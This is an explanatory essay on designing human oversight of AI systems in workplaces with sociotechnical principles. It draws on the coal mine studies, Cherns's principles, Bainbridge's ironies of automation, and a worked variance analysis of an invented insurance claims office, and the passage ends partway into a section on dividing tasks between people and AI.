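# Designing human oversight of AI at work with sociotechnical principles

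## What sociotechnical design and human oversight are

Sociotechnical design is an approach to planning work in which designers treat people, technology and organisation as one system and design them together. It began with studies of British coal mines after the Second World War. Human oversight of AI is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to reduce its risks. An overseer may be a clerk who checks letters drafted by AI, a radiologist who reads scans alongside a diagnostic tool, or a manager who tracks a system's monthly error rates.

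Whether an overseer can do the job depends partly on the person, but also on what the system shows, how many cases arrive in an hour, who has the authority to overrule the output, and whether the overseer still practises the skill needed to check it. These are all choices about how to organise work, and sociotechnical researchers have studied such choices for more than seventy years.

### The coal mines

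Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth began the mining studies around 1949, just after Britain had nationalised its coal industry. Trist was a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, and Bamforth, a former miner, was training there as a researcher. Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that productivity was not rising in step with mechanisation, that men were leaving the pits for factory jobs, and that absence averaged 20%.

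In the unmechanised pits, small groups of miners had taken responsibility for the whole cycle of getting coal and had largely run themselves. Mechanised longwall mining ended this. A longwall is a long, continuous coal face, and working it took a fixed sequence of tasks over three shifts. The first shift cut under the coal by machine and blasted it loose. The second shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped the roof. The third moved the conveyor and supports forward, while other men enlarged the tunnels. Managers gave each man a single task and left the coordination to supervisors, whose methods, by Trist's account, became coercive. In their 1951 paper, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, Trist and Bamforth argued that the change had destroyed the self-organising groups that safety and output had depended on.

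Bamforth had also come across an exception in the Haighmoor seam, at the Yorkshire colliery where he used to work. Better roof control there had made short faces practical, and the men had proposed working them in groups that exchanged roles and shifts with little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high. The regional coal board stopped the research, objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper, and said such groups would never work on a longwall.

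Trist, Higgin and colleagues could test that claim in the pits of north-west Durham, where they found longwall teams that already worked in something like the old way with the newer equipment. *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised version of two chapters from their 1963 book, compares two faces in the same seam, with the same cutting technology and the same set of tasks. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and its own pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men worked as one team and shared one pay packet equally. They learned several tasks and rotated tasks and shifts under rules they had made themselves.

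| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Output, as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| of which: no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| of which: accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks worked before the face first lost a cut | 12 | more than 65 |

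The composite face produced 5.3 tons per man per shift and the conventional face 3.5, but the composite face had thicker coal and better haulage. The researchers therefore compared each face's output with an estimate of what it could have produced. The 78% figure is fully adjusted for the conventional face's poorer haulage; without that adjustment it is 67%. Trist's later summary leaves out these differences, describing the composite face's output as 25% higher than that of a face "similar in every respect".

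The conventional team's pay system helps explain the gap. The men who cut the coal earned by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving some of it for the next shift to dig out. The men who shovelled earned by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hinder the men who had to move them. On average, the shovellers also left 11% of the coal behind, which the following shift cleared for extra pay. The conventional team spent 32% of its time at the face on work outside the planned cycle. Work that one group had made for another took up 25% of its total time there. Because every such job earned money, no group had a reason to stop making it. The first-line supervisors spent their days haggling over a price list of 170 items, compared with seven on the composite team's list.

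This comparison covers one face of each kind, and Trist and colleagues claim to have established the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size. The two faces also differed in how the men earned their pay as well as in how they divided the work, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of rotation from the effect of a shared wage. A second comparison partly separates them. It set the composite team against a team on the adjacent face, under the same pay agreement, whose members shared their pay but mostly stuck to one job each. The team that rotated freely extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the seam deteriorated and the load rose, one-day absences doubled in the team with fixed jobs but barely changed in the other, which could spread the worst of the work around. With pay held constant, the way work was organised still made a small difference to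 output and a larger one to how the men withstood strain.

### Joint optimisation

Trist concluded from the mines that economic performance and job satisfaction both depend on how well the technical and social parts of a work system fit each other. Joint optimisation means designing the two parts together, since optimising one alone can make the whole system worse. Single-task jobs on the conventional coalface looked efficient when each task was considered separately, but losses arose between tasks, where no group was responsible.

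The Durham comparison held the machinery constant and varied the organisation, so it is good evidence that people can be organised around a given technology in better and worse ways. It supports the other half of this idea less well, because nobody in Durham redesigned the machinery to suit the team. The Haighmoor seam comes closer to that, because a technical change and a new division of labour arrived there together, but Trist describes it without comparable measurements.

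Good results did not make the approach spread. The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham findings, but it did nothing with them because it had other priorities. In *Socio-Technical Design*, the information systems scholar Enid Mumford reports that many companies tried to restructure along these lines in the 1970s, but few of the attempts had any long-term success. Managers found bureaucracy safer. Even a sound sociotechnical design for AI oversight could fail in the same way if managers do not want to give up control over how people work.

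### The principles of Cherns and Clegg

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, summarised this tradition in nine principles, which he published in 1976 as *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* and revised in 1987. He argued for them on grounds of efficiency and reliability, whereas Mumford names humane work and workplace democracy as the movement's two most important objectives. Cherns's argument gives even an organisation that cares only about catching AI errors a reason to adopt most of the principles. Five of his ideas apply directly to oversight. They can be illustrated with the invented example of a claims office at an insurer, where an AI system drafts a decision on every claim and human handlers review the drafts.

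Designers should specify no more than is essential, a principle Cherns called minimal critical specification. Mumford notes that people often interpret it as giving a group clear objectives and letting it choose the method. The composite miners met a fixed production schedule and worked out the rotation themselves. In the invented claims office, management would have to specify which errors must never reach a customer and which claims need a second signature, but not the order in which a handler reads the file.

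People should control variances as near as possible to where they arise. A variance is a deviation from what the process should produce, such as coal left on the face or a claim valued wrongly. Cherns wanted the group that meets the problem to solve it, rather than a supervisor. AI makes this principle somewhat harder to apply, because a handler can correct a wrong draft, but its cause may lie in the model or the data, which the handler cannot change. Control near the source then requires that the handler can correct the case and quickly reach someone who can fix the system.

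Information should go first to the people who will act on it. Companies often send figures on a group's efficiency to management, when the group could use them sooner. In the claims office, the handlers should be the first to learn which of their corrections proved right and where recent drafts went wrong.

People who are responsible for a result should have the resources to achieve it and the authority to use them. This principle is missing from the 1976 list as Mumford reproduces it, but it appears as "Power and Authority" in the list of Cherns's principles in a Japanese history of the field, 森田 (2007), *ソシオ・テクニカル・デザインの原則の展開と今日的意義*. Mumford makes a related distinction between groups that have the authority to decide but may lack the means, such as a good information system, and groups that have both. An overseer who can reject drafts but has no way of telling which ones to reject is in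 the first group.

Cherns used the term "incompletion" for the idea that the design of a work system is never finished. New demands keep arriving, so the people who run the system have to keep rethinking its structure and objectives. This is quite relevant to AI, since a supplier may replace the model behind a tool while the procedures for checking its output stay the same.

In 2000 the psychologist Chris Clegg extended the list to 19 principles, in *Sociotechnical Principles for System Design*, and sorted them into three groups. The meta-principles express a general view of design, for instance that it is systemic and always involves choices. The content principles describe what a new work system should look like. Here Clegg kept the rule about controlling problems at their source and made dividing work, both among people and between people and machines, an explicit design task. The process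 principles cover the design project itself: managers and users should own the system, evaluation is an essential part of design, and the project needs proper resources. Cherns had mostly described good work, and Clegg added a good deal about who should design it and about checking whether the design succeeded.

The other half of the approach is resilience engineering, which researchers such as Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed from the study of safety in fields like aviation and nuclear power. They study how a work system keeps functioning through disturbances, including those its designers did not foresee, which requires the ability to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. Hollnagel and Woods also proposed treating a person and a machine as one "joint cognitive system", which is judged by whether the two together can understand a situation, predict how it will develop and influence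 it, and so stay in control. A competent person and an accurate machine can still work poorly together if the person cannot tell what the machine is doing or when it is about to reach its limits.

### What counts as human oversight

Sociotechnical researchers encountered something like the overseer's job around 1960, when the Tavistock group began studying chemical plants and power stations. As Trist described it, the worker now stood outside the technology, adjusting, interpreting and monitoring it. With AI, this kind of work has spread to offices, hospitals and courts. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it has been much less clear what such oversight consists of.

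*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight from a 2025 research seminar. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

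Several parts of this definition affect design. Because oversight must be "deliberate", an organisation has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Simply having a person near the system is not enough. Monitoring can mean watching single outputs or following aggregate figures over weeks, so the work may be divided among several people at different levels. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case or sending the system back for retraining. Overseers must understand when action is needed and be able to bring it about. The measure of effectiveness is perhaps the most demanding part, because signing off every output is effective only if it makes harm rarer or milder. The word "sufficiently" doesn't specify how much risk may remain, so somebody has to decide that for each use.

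Gaube and colleagues distinguish three grades of effectiveness, each more demanding than the one before. An example from elsewhere in their paper, an AI tool that checks head scans for bleeding, can illustrate them.

- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. The radiologist reads the scans unaided when the tool breaks down or meets a kind of image it cannot process. This requires enough awareness of the situation to take over safely.
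- Error detection: a person recognises inadequate output and decides whether to override it. The radiologist notices a bleed that the tool has missed. Success depends on whether the error is detectable at all, whether this person can detect it, and whether the available remedy works.
- Synergy: a person overrides the wrong outputs and relies on the sound ones, up to the point where the two together outperform either alone. The radiologist catches the missed bleeds without also overruling the tool where it was right.

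The gap between error detection and synergy is easy to underestimate. An overseer who catches many errors can still do more harm than good by "correcting" sound outputs, especially when the system is usually right and there are few errors to catch. Counting caught errors does not measure this harm. Some uses do not need synergy. A reliable handover may be enough if the purpose is to keep a service going during a breakdown. An organisation should therefore decide which of the three grades it wants before it designs the overseer's job, because each calls for different skills and information.

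Oversight can also do less visible harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to prevent it.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why the overseer's job tends to turn out badly. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from flight decks. A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient will try to automate the operator away, but can automate only tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought about supporting. Typically, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

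Taking over is the harder of the two, and automation undermines the ability to do it. Physical skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process suffers too, because people more easily recall what they use often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by applying it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, which takes time to work out. In manually run plants, they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. An operator takes over when something is already wrong, which is when the task demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

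Bainbridge saw little hope for pure monitoring. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Keeping a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, if engineers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster and using more dimensions than a person can follow in real time. If the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the human should reject a decision. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training that person.

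Bainbridge's argument may carry over only in part to AI at work. She drew on a small set of studies and on plant experience, and she did not measure how fast skills fade or how many faults go unnoticed. Some of her worries are also weaker in an office than in a control room, because a claims handler can put a file aside and think, and Bainbridge herself remarked that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Other worries are stronger. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a wrong figure in a fluent letter is easy to miss. A partial answer to her dilemma about judging a superior machine is to give the overseer an independent check, such as a phone call to the claimant, a physical inspection or knowledge of local circumstances, so that they don't have to out-reason the system on the same data. Without such a check, it is doubtful that adding a person makes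 the system much safer.

### The steps of the design

Telling overseers to be more careful removes none of these difficulties, because they come from the way designers and managers have arranged the work. An organisation that wants effective oversight has to take a series of design decisions, roughly in the order below, and will often have to return to earlier ones:

1. Analyse the work together with the people who do it, including what they do that no procedure mentions.
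2. Divide the tasks between people and AI on purpose, so that people do not simply inherit whatever resisted automation.
3. Design the overseer's job so that it maintains skill and attention.
4. Give overseers the information to recognise a wrong output and the power to stop or change it.
5. Match accountability to control, so that nobody answers for an outcome they could not influence.
6. Organise and staff the oversight, with enough people and enough time at each level.
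7. Prepare for failures and for situations that no one has foreseen.
8. Test whether the oversight works before relying on it, and revise it after launch.

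## Analysing the work with the people who do it

An organisation that buys an AI tool before asking how its staff should oversee it has already made most of the design decisions, often without noticing. McKay, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Socio-Technical Systems*, observe that many design methods include people only as users of a product and not as parts of the system. By the time specialists improve the interface or invite staff to workshops, somebody has decided which functions the technology will perform and who counts as a user. McKay and colleagues ask what these choices were based on and whether others could audit or undo them. Experts who make these decisions early tend to follow their own assumptions and convenience, and to see technology as the solution to any problem. This leaves users and clients with fewer options.

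Another, more practical reason to study the work first is that an organisation can't tell which errors an AI system would remove, pass along faster or add until it knows where its current errors start. Suppose that most wrong decisions in the invented claims office came from missing documents. A system that drafts letters wouldn't prevent those errors, but a better web form might. The people doing the analysis must therefore be free to conclude that some part of the work needs no AI. Their analysis also gives the organisation a record of error rates and handling times from before the change, which it needs to tell later whether oversight has made things better.

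### Work as imagined and work as done

Work as imagined is the job as procedures describe it, and work as done is the job as people perform it. Designers usually have easy access only to work as imagined, because it is written down.

*AI Agents and Human Performance*, a blog post by the consultancy Human Reliability, gives an example from intensive care. Its author, Dominic Furniss, had worked on a research project about AI and automation in hospitals. When the researchers mapped what nurses did, they found that nurses sometimes gave a drug without a prescription, against hospital rules, when a patient needed it urgently and no doctor was available. The nurses had their own sense of when this was acceptable, and saw less risk if the nurse was experienced, the drug was not very potent, or the patient was already receiving it. The researchers considered a system in which the nurse would record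 the drug and a doctor would immediately get a request to review it. The nurses said that this could never go into the design, and that they were uneasy about management hearing of the practice at all, because managers would "double down and exclude it".

This is one practitioner's recollection, and it doesn't include how often nurses did this or whether patients came to harm, so it isn't evidence that the practice was safe. It does illustrate the designer's problem. A prescribing system built from the written rules would have blocked the drug, and nurses would then have had to delay treatment or find a new way around the system, perhaps a more dangerous one. Observing the practice doesn't settle whether it should continue. The hospital wants drugs to be both authorised and on time, and before anyone automates the prescription, it has to decide what happens when it can't have both.

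Such a gap is normal, even when staff are careful. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that managers' regulations take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. Day to day, people more often follow conventions, which develop gradually because they solve coordination problems. People pass these conventions on partly through informal talk. Staff will develop conventions around an AI tool too. Within a few months, a rule that handlers must read every file before approving a draft may turn into a shared understanding about which files are worth opening.

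Interviews alone tend to produce the official version of a job. People may be afraid to describe a shortcut, and experts often no longer notice what they do. It therefore helps to sit beside several people and follow cases from start to finish, on bad days as well as quiet ones. Questions about the last difficult case get better answers than questions about a typical one, and it also helps to ask what a new colleague would get wrong. Private aids, such as a handwritten list of exceptions or a personal spreadsheet, usually show where the official system falls short. Analysts should then let the people they watched correct their description of the work. The experience with the nurses suggests that analysts also need to agree beforehand who will see the notes, and to report practices without names.

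In the invented claims office, the procedure might require a handler to read the file, check the policy and value the damage. An observer might find that experienced handlers also phone the roofer when an estimate looks odd, and take extra care with files from one repair firm that always charges round sums. None of these checks appears in the file, so an AI system that drafts decisions from it will not make them. If managers then set the review time by how long it takes to read a draft, handlers will stop phoning the roofer, although nobody decided that they should.

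### Variance analysis in a claims office

Observation produces a lot of detail, and designers need a way to decide which parts matter. The sociotechnical tradition's main tool for this is variance analysis, a systematic search for the variances in a process. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) describes how the early researchers did it. They grouped tasks into "unit operations", each a logical whole, noted the variances in each, and looked for ways the work group could control them better. They also covered supporting activities such as maintenance and supplies, and asked workers how they saw their own roles.

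When work will involve AI, Human Reliability recommends mapping it twice, first as people do it now and then as people and AI would do it together, with each step assigned to one or the other and every handover marked. The example below shows the second map for the invented insurer's planned system. The office has 12 handlers who each work 390 minutes a day, or 4,680 minutes in total. It receives 600 claims a day, and in a trial the AI system's draft decisions were materially wrong for 24 of them. A reviewing handler catches 70% of the wrong drafts, so about 7 wrong decisions a day would still reach customers.

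The analysts begin by setting the boundary of the system, which determines what errors they can see. If they treat the process as ending when the letter goes out, they will never learn about errors that surface on appeal, because another department handles appeals. Cherns wanted boundaries to fall at natural breaks in the work, such as a change of technology or a gap in time, but he also wanted knowledge to cross them. Here the analysts keep the handlers' process as their subject but include what the appeals team learns about it. They also include the supplier's updates to the AI model, which are a form of maintenance.

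Next, they divide the process into operations. It is useful to divide it wherever the material changes state. This office has five operations: intake, reading the documents, checking cover, valuing the damage and writing the decision. For example, intake produces a file, reading produces a set of dates and figures, and the cover check produces a yes or no. An operation should not simply be whatever one department or one piece of software does. The AI system performs the last four operations in a few seconds and produces one draft, so an analyst who treated "the AI" as a single operation could not locate an error inside it.

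The team then lists the variances, drawing on observation, complaints, appeals and the memory of people who do the work. A real list would be long, but four are enough here:

- A page is missing or unreadable (intake).
- The system takes a wrong date or figure from a document (reading the documents).
- The system applies the wrong policy terms (checking cover).
- The system values the damage wrongly (valuing the damage).

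Writing the decision has no variance of its own in this short list, though a fluent letter can hide errors from the earlier steps.

A list made only from past human mistakes will miss some of the mistakes an AI system makes. Human Reliability gives a second-hand account of a system that was asked to find patterns in incident reports and returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents, most or all of which merely mentioned equipment with glass parts. A person sorting the same reports would be unlikely to make that mistake hundreds of times. The team therefore needs trial output from the AI system as well as the handlers' experience, and should expect its list to remain incomplete.

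The fourth step is to chart which variance can cause which. Each row below is a cause and each column an effect.

| | Date or figure misread | Wrong policy terms | Damage valued wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page missing or unreadable | yes | only through a misreading | yes |
| Date or figure misread | – | yes | yes |
| Wrong policy terms | no | – | yes |
| Damage valued wrongly | no | no | – |

Wrong valuations can come from any of the other three variances. If the office counted errors only by where they showed up, it would probably conclude that valuation was its weakest step, and might spend money on a better valuation model when many of the faults lay in the figures going into it.

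The team uses the chart to pick the key variances, which are the few that deserve their own control. It should consider how much harm a variance does, how often it occurs, how many others it causes and how late anyone notices it. In this example, a missing page and a misread date each lead directly to two other problems. A missing page is fairly easy to see, but a misread date can pass through every later step. The last step of the analysis is a table of how the office currently controls each variance, which shows this difference.

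| Variance | Where it arises | Where someone notices it | Who corrects it, and with what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page missing or unreadable | Intake | Reading the documents | Handler, by asking the claimant for the page |
| Date or figure misread | Reading the documents | Appeal, weeks later | Appeals officer, with the original documents |
| Wrong policy terms | Checking cover | Review of the draft | Handler, with the policy |
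| Damage valued wrongly | Valuing the damage | Review of the draft, or on appeal | Handler or appeals officer, with photographs and repair prices |

To see how a misread date can lead to a wrong refusal, suppose that a customer's policy ended on 31 March. A storm damaged her roof on 28 March, and the roofer dated his invoice 4 April. The AI system takes 4 April as the date of the damage. The cover check then correctly finds that 4 April is outside the policy period, and the system drafts a refusal. The handler reviewing the claim sees a summary with a date of damage, a policy end date and a refusal that follows from the two, and so has no reason to open the invoice. The customer appeals, an appeals officer reads the original documents and pays the claim, and the case is closed. Neither the handler nor anyone responsible for the AI system hears about the mistake.

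Asking handlers to review more carefully would be a weak remedy, because they can't see the information they would need. Cherns wanted variances controlled near their source only when designers could not eliminate them. The office can partly eliminate this one by giving the date of the damage its own field on the claim form, so that customers don't enter it somewhere in a paragraph of text. Before checking cover, the system can then compare that date with the one it has read from the documents. If the two differ, the claim stops, and a handler sees both dates next to the passages they came from, corrects the wrong one and restarts the process. The handlers and the person responsible for the system receive a weekly count of these corrections by type of document.

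If this control stops 60 of the 600 claims each day and each stopped claim takes a minute and a half to sort out, the office spends 90 minutes on them, or about 2% of its working time. If the comparison is badly set up and stops 300 claims, that rises to 450 minutes, nearly 10%, and handlers will probably start to click through without looking. The control also fails when the customer has entered the wrong date herself. It is still likely to be much better than an appeal, which takes weeks and depends on the customer knowing that she can make one.

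Appeals are also a one-sided source of information about errors. Customers appeal against refusals and low payments, but hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too high. An office that relies on appeals to find its errors will therefore see only those that hurt customers, and if it corrects only those, its decisions may drift towards overpayment. To find errors in the customer's favour, someone has to check a sample of accepted claims against the original documents.

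### Evidence for control at the source

The idea of correcting problems where they arise came out of studies such as those of the coal mines, but factory research from around 1990 tested it more directly. In *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) compared two ways of designing the job of operating computer-controlled assembly machines. Under "specialist control", the more common arrangement, operators ran and monitored the machines, and specialists such as engineers dealt with problems. Under "operator control", operators dealt with most problems themselves. When the operators' jobs were changed from specialist control to operator control, downtime fell, especially on high-variance machines, which had more problems. Operators also found the work itself more satisfying and, perhaps surprisingly given their added responsibility,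 felt under less pressure.

There are two plausible reasons why downtime would fall, and simple arithmetic helps to separate them:

total downtime = number of stoppages × average length of a stoppage

If operators only save the time they used to spend waiting for an engineer, stoppages get shorter but not less frequent. If they use and extend their knowledge of the machine to prevent faults, stoppages become less frequent. Data from computer-controlled machine tools, whose operators had learned basic maintenance and fault correction, clearly supported the prevention explanation.

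*Operator work design and robotics system performance* (Wall, Jackson and Davids, 1992) compared 101 shifts on a robotics line before operators took on more responsibility for faults with 127 shifts afterwards. The line's working time increased progressively. The first gains came from responding to faults more quickly, which reduced downtime per incident, and later gains came from preventing faults. A trial that stopped after the first few weeks would have missed the gains from prevention. An organisation that gives overseers more control should therefore probably not judge the change by its first month.

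In another factory programme, giving operators of complex equipment more responsibility for managing faults didn't improve performance as expected. Investigations pointed to a lack of feedback. Once operators got specific, timely feedback on the faults they could correct themselves, they relied less on engineers and the machines ran more of the time. The invented insurer would have the same problem if it gave handlers full authority to correct drafts but never told them which corrections had been right.

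The arithmetic applies fairly well to AI oversight. The number of stoppages corresponds to the number of wrong drafts, and the length of a stoppage to the time between an error and its correction. Stopping the roof claim before the cover check cuts that time from weeks to minutes or hours. Reducing the number of wrong drafts is harder. An operator could often prevent the next fault by treating the machine differently, but a handler needs somebody else to change the claim form, the comparison rules or the model.

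A more serious limit to the analogy is that everyone can see when a machine has stopped, but a wrong draft looks like a right one. The factory studies are good evidence for letting people fix faults they know about, but much weaker evidence that people will notice faults in the first place. Wall and Jackson also worked on both of the named studies, so similar results from unrelated groups, and from offices, would be more reassuring. Still, the studies include measurements of machine performance over time, which is considerably better than asking managers whether a redesign went well.

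### The record of redesign, and what else could explain it

It is harder to judge how well sociotechnical redesign has worked overall. Mumford reports that William Pasmore assessed the approach's results positively in *Human Relations* in 1985. However, any overview of published cases is likely to look better than the full record, because companies have little reason to invite researchers to write about failed experiments.

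John Kelly's *A Reappraisal of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (1978) re-examined the case studies from which the theory was partly derived. Kelly concluded that there had never been a single sociotechnical school, and that the autonomy of "autonomous" work groups was limited and subordinate to particular economic objectives. On this reading, managers let a group organise itself only as far as this served output. AI oversight could be limited in the same way. A claims handler may have the right to stop a claim only as long as stopping claims doesn't affect the daily total.

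A related objection is that something other than the new way of working produced the gains. Redesigns often came with higher pay or a new pay system, so people may have worked harder for the money. Managers may have removed surplus posts at the same time, which raises output per head even if the remaining people work as before. The new teams may also have done better because their members were volunteers or the best workers on the site.

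The robotics line clearly shows the pay problem, because a new payment system led operators to take more responsibility. Wall and colleagues therefore can't fully separate the effect of control from the effect of pay. The order of the gains helps a little. Better-paid operators might well hurry to restart a stopped line, but it is less obvious why pay alone would make stoppages rarer some time later. Even so, money could have given them a reason to learn how to prevent faults. Wall and colleagues' 1990 finding is somewhat stronger evidence. If extra effort or enthusiasm explained the drop in downtime, every machine should have improved somewhat. The theory instead predicts the most improvement where there are the most problems to control, and this is what they observed. However, the worst machines may have improved most simply because they had the most room to improve.

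Sociotechnical designers can also reply that pay is part of the work system, and so part of the design. Mumford reports that Danish companies found in the 1970s that group work needed a payment system that reinforced it. If so, a gain that depends on pay still counts in favour of designing the parts together. But it doesn't support the narrower claim that autonomy itself raises performance. The second Durham comparison, which held pay constant, found only a small effect on output. It is probably fair to say that giving people control over the problems they meet helps with difficult and variable work, but that nobody has measured well how much it helps across different kinds of workplace.

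An organisation can at least avoid confusing the effects of its own changes by making them one at a time. If the insurer introduces an accuracy bonus, removes two posts and moves the date check upstream in the same month, it won't be able to tell which of the three changed its error rate.

The national programmes of the 1960s and 1970s add some evidence about the conditions a redesign needs. Mumford describes Norway's experiments as generally successful, but workers tended to assume that any change that came from management would be for the worse, and engineers saw some of the changes as a threat to their status. Sweden had 500 to 1,000 work improvement projects under way by 1973. At Volvo's Kalmar plant, where a single group assembled an entire car, self-managing groups separated by space and time found it harder to coordinate than groups run bureaucratically, and they needed excellent information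 systems. Claims handlers who work from home are separated in the same way. In Italy, employers abandoned the proposed changes after the economic crisis of 1974. In Denmark, the conditions for success included a stable and financially healthy company, a history of cooperation, and enthusiastic senior managers. Change was extremely difficult while companies were laying people off.

### Who takes part, and in which decisions

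Cherns's first principle, compatibility, is that the way people design a system should match what they want from it. An insurer that wants claims handlers to challenge a machine's decisions will undermine that aim if it doesn't let them challenge anything when it designs their jobs.

For the invented claims office, a design group would need experienced and new handlers, someone from intake, someone from appeals, a supervisor, and a technical specialist who knows what can be changed in the AI system, so that together they see every part of the process. Experienced handlers know the exceptions, and new ones can still say what confused them. Colleagues should choose at least some of the members, since managers may be tempted to pick people who already like the tool. The group may not agree. In the Danish programmes, employees had different interests and wanted different solutions. In the claims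 office, an appeals officer who wants fewer wrong refusals may well ask for checks that slow the handlers down.

Mumford worked in this way from the 1960s, mostly on computer systems for offices. In the 1970s nearly all her projects helped lower-level clerical staff in manufacturers, hospitals and banks to reorganise their work around new systems for tasks such as sales accounts, stock control and invoicing. Her method became known as ETHICS, short for Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems. A group that includes the future users looks for variances in the present work and asks how well people's jobs suit them. It sets objectives for efficiency and job satisfaction, works out technical and social options, and chooses the combination that best meets both sets of objectives. The variance analysis above would cover efficiency, but the group would also need to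 find out which parts of the job handlers value and would not want to hand over. Managers could easily skip this step because it doesn't directly reduce errors.

Companies agreed to this because they knew little about computers, wanted staff to accept the new systems and use them well, and in Britain had to deal with the trade unions. Mumford also mentions that companies built a major part of most of these systems in-house, so a systems designer could sit down with the clerks and change the program. But when an insurer buys an AI service from an outside supplier, its handlers can ask for the date comparison, and whether they get it depends on a contract and on a supplier with many other customers. For AI, this dependence may be a bigger obstacle to participation than any reluctance among managers.

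Works councils, which represent employees within a company in Germany and some other countries, offer a more formal route. Mumford recounts that in West Germany in the 1970s, the works council had to agree to any plan for reorganisation, and unions trained council members in managing change. Sociotechnical consultants from other countries objected that this left out the workers on the shop floor. A council with legal rights can make an employer wait, which a design group of clerks cannot, but its members may not know, as the clerks do, how the date on a roofer's invoice ends up in a refusal letter. It would probably be sensible for the council to negotiate the terms, including job security and the use of monitoring data, and for the people who handle claims to analyse the work.

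Winby and Xu (2025) apply the same ideas to AI in *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)*. They recommend "deliberations", a method from the 1980s in which a group weighs the options on a specific issue, drawing on evidence and several perspectives. Users take part in the decision, and the outcome frequently changes the design of their work as well as the tool. In the claims office, one deliberation might deal only with refusals that depend on a date. That subject is more manageable than "our AI strategy", and a handler is likely to know more about it than anyone else in the room. Winby and Xu present deliberations as part of a framework that organisations can use to assess and improve their practice. The framework offers a reasonable format for participation, but it doesn't measure how much participation improves oversight.

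Herrmann adds a reason to keep the group together after launch. Handing tasks to an AI system can create new tasks for people, and staff negotiate how to use and adapt a tool over time, sometimes in ways its designers never intended. The analysis made before launch will therefore become less and less accurate.

Participation is weakest when managers have already bought the system. They then invite staff to help design something whose main features are fixed, and staff usually realise this quickly. Even then, a group can still influence which claims go to the AI system, at what point a claim waits for a person, what handlers see beside a draft, how much time they have for review, and what would lead the office to switch the system off. Managers should say plainly which decisions are open and which are not. If staff also expect to lose their jobs to the system, the analysis will suffer, because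 people have little reason to explain their best methods when the project may replace them.

The insurer would do better to analyse the work before asking suppliers for offers. Because of the misread date, the contract would then require the system to show the passage each date came from and to let the insurer halt a claim between reading and checking cover. Before the insurer signs, the handlers can still advise against using the AI system for one of the five operations, and managers can follow that advice without cancelling anything.

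## Dividing tasks between people and AI

Once an organisation knows how its people do the work and where errors start, it can decide which parts to give to an AI system. Researchers call this "function allocation". A finished product already has an allocation built in. For example, a tool that drafts claims decisions leaves the claims handler little to do except approve them.

Cummings (2014) wrote in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that little progress had been made on dividing tasks between people and machines in the more than 60 years since the problem was recognized. There have been many proposals, though, and even the oldest rules probably still guide many AI projects.

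### Automating whatever can be automated

The simplest rule is to automate every task that existing technology can do and give people the rest. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, calls this leftover allocation. Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002) point out in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool* that this approach treats machines as a guarantee of efficiency and safety, and people as a source of faults. It produces the leftover job that Bainbridge described. In the invented claims office, handlers might be left to deal with unreadable files and angry callers, and to approve everything else by pressing a button.

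A similar approach, economic allocation, gives each task to the person or the machine, whichever is cheaper. Grote and colleagues object that this ignores whatever is hard to price, such as know-how. For example, the accounts include the few minutes a handler spends calling a roofer, but not the knowledge of local repair prices that the handler picks up on such calls.

A designer can follow either rule without considering whether the remaining tasks add up to a job that a person can do. This omission matters a great deal if the remaining task is to check the machine, but hardly at all if the machine's work needs no watching.

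### Comparing abilities: Fitts's list

A more careful rule is to give each task to the person or the AI, depending on which does it better. The best-known basis for this rule is a list in a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts.

| People appeared to be better at | Machines appeared to be better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
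| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

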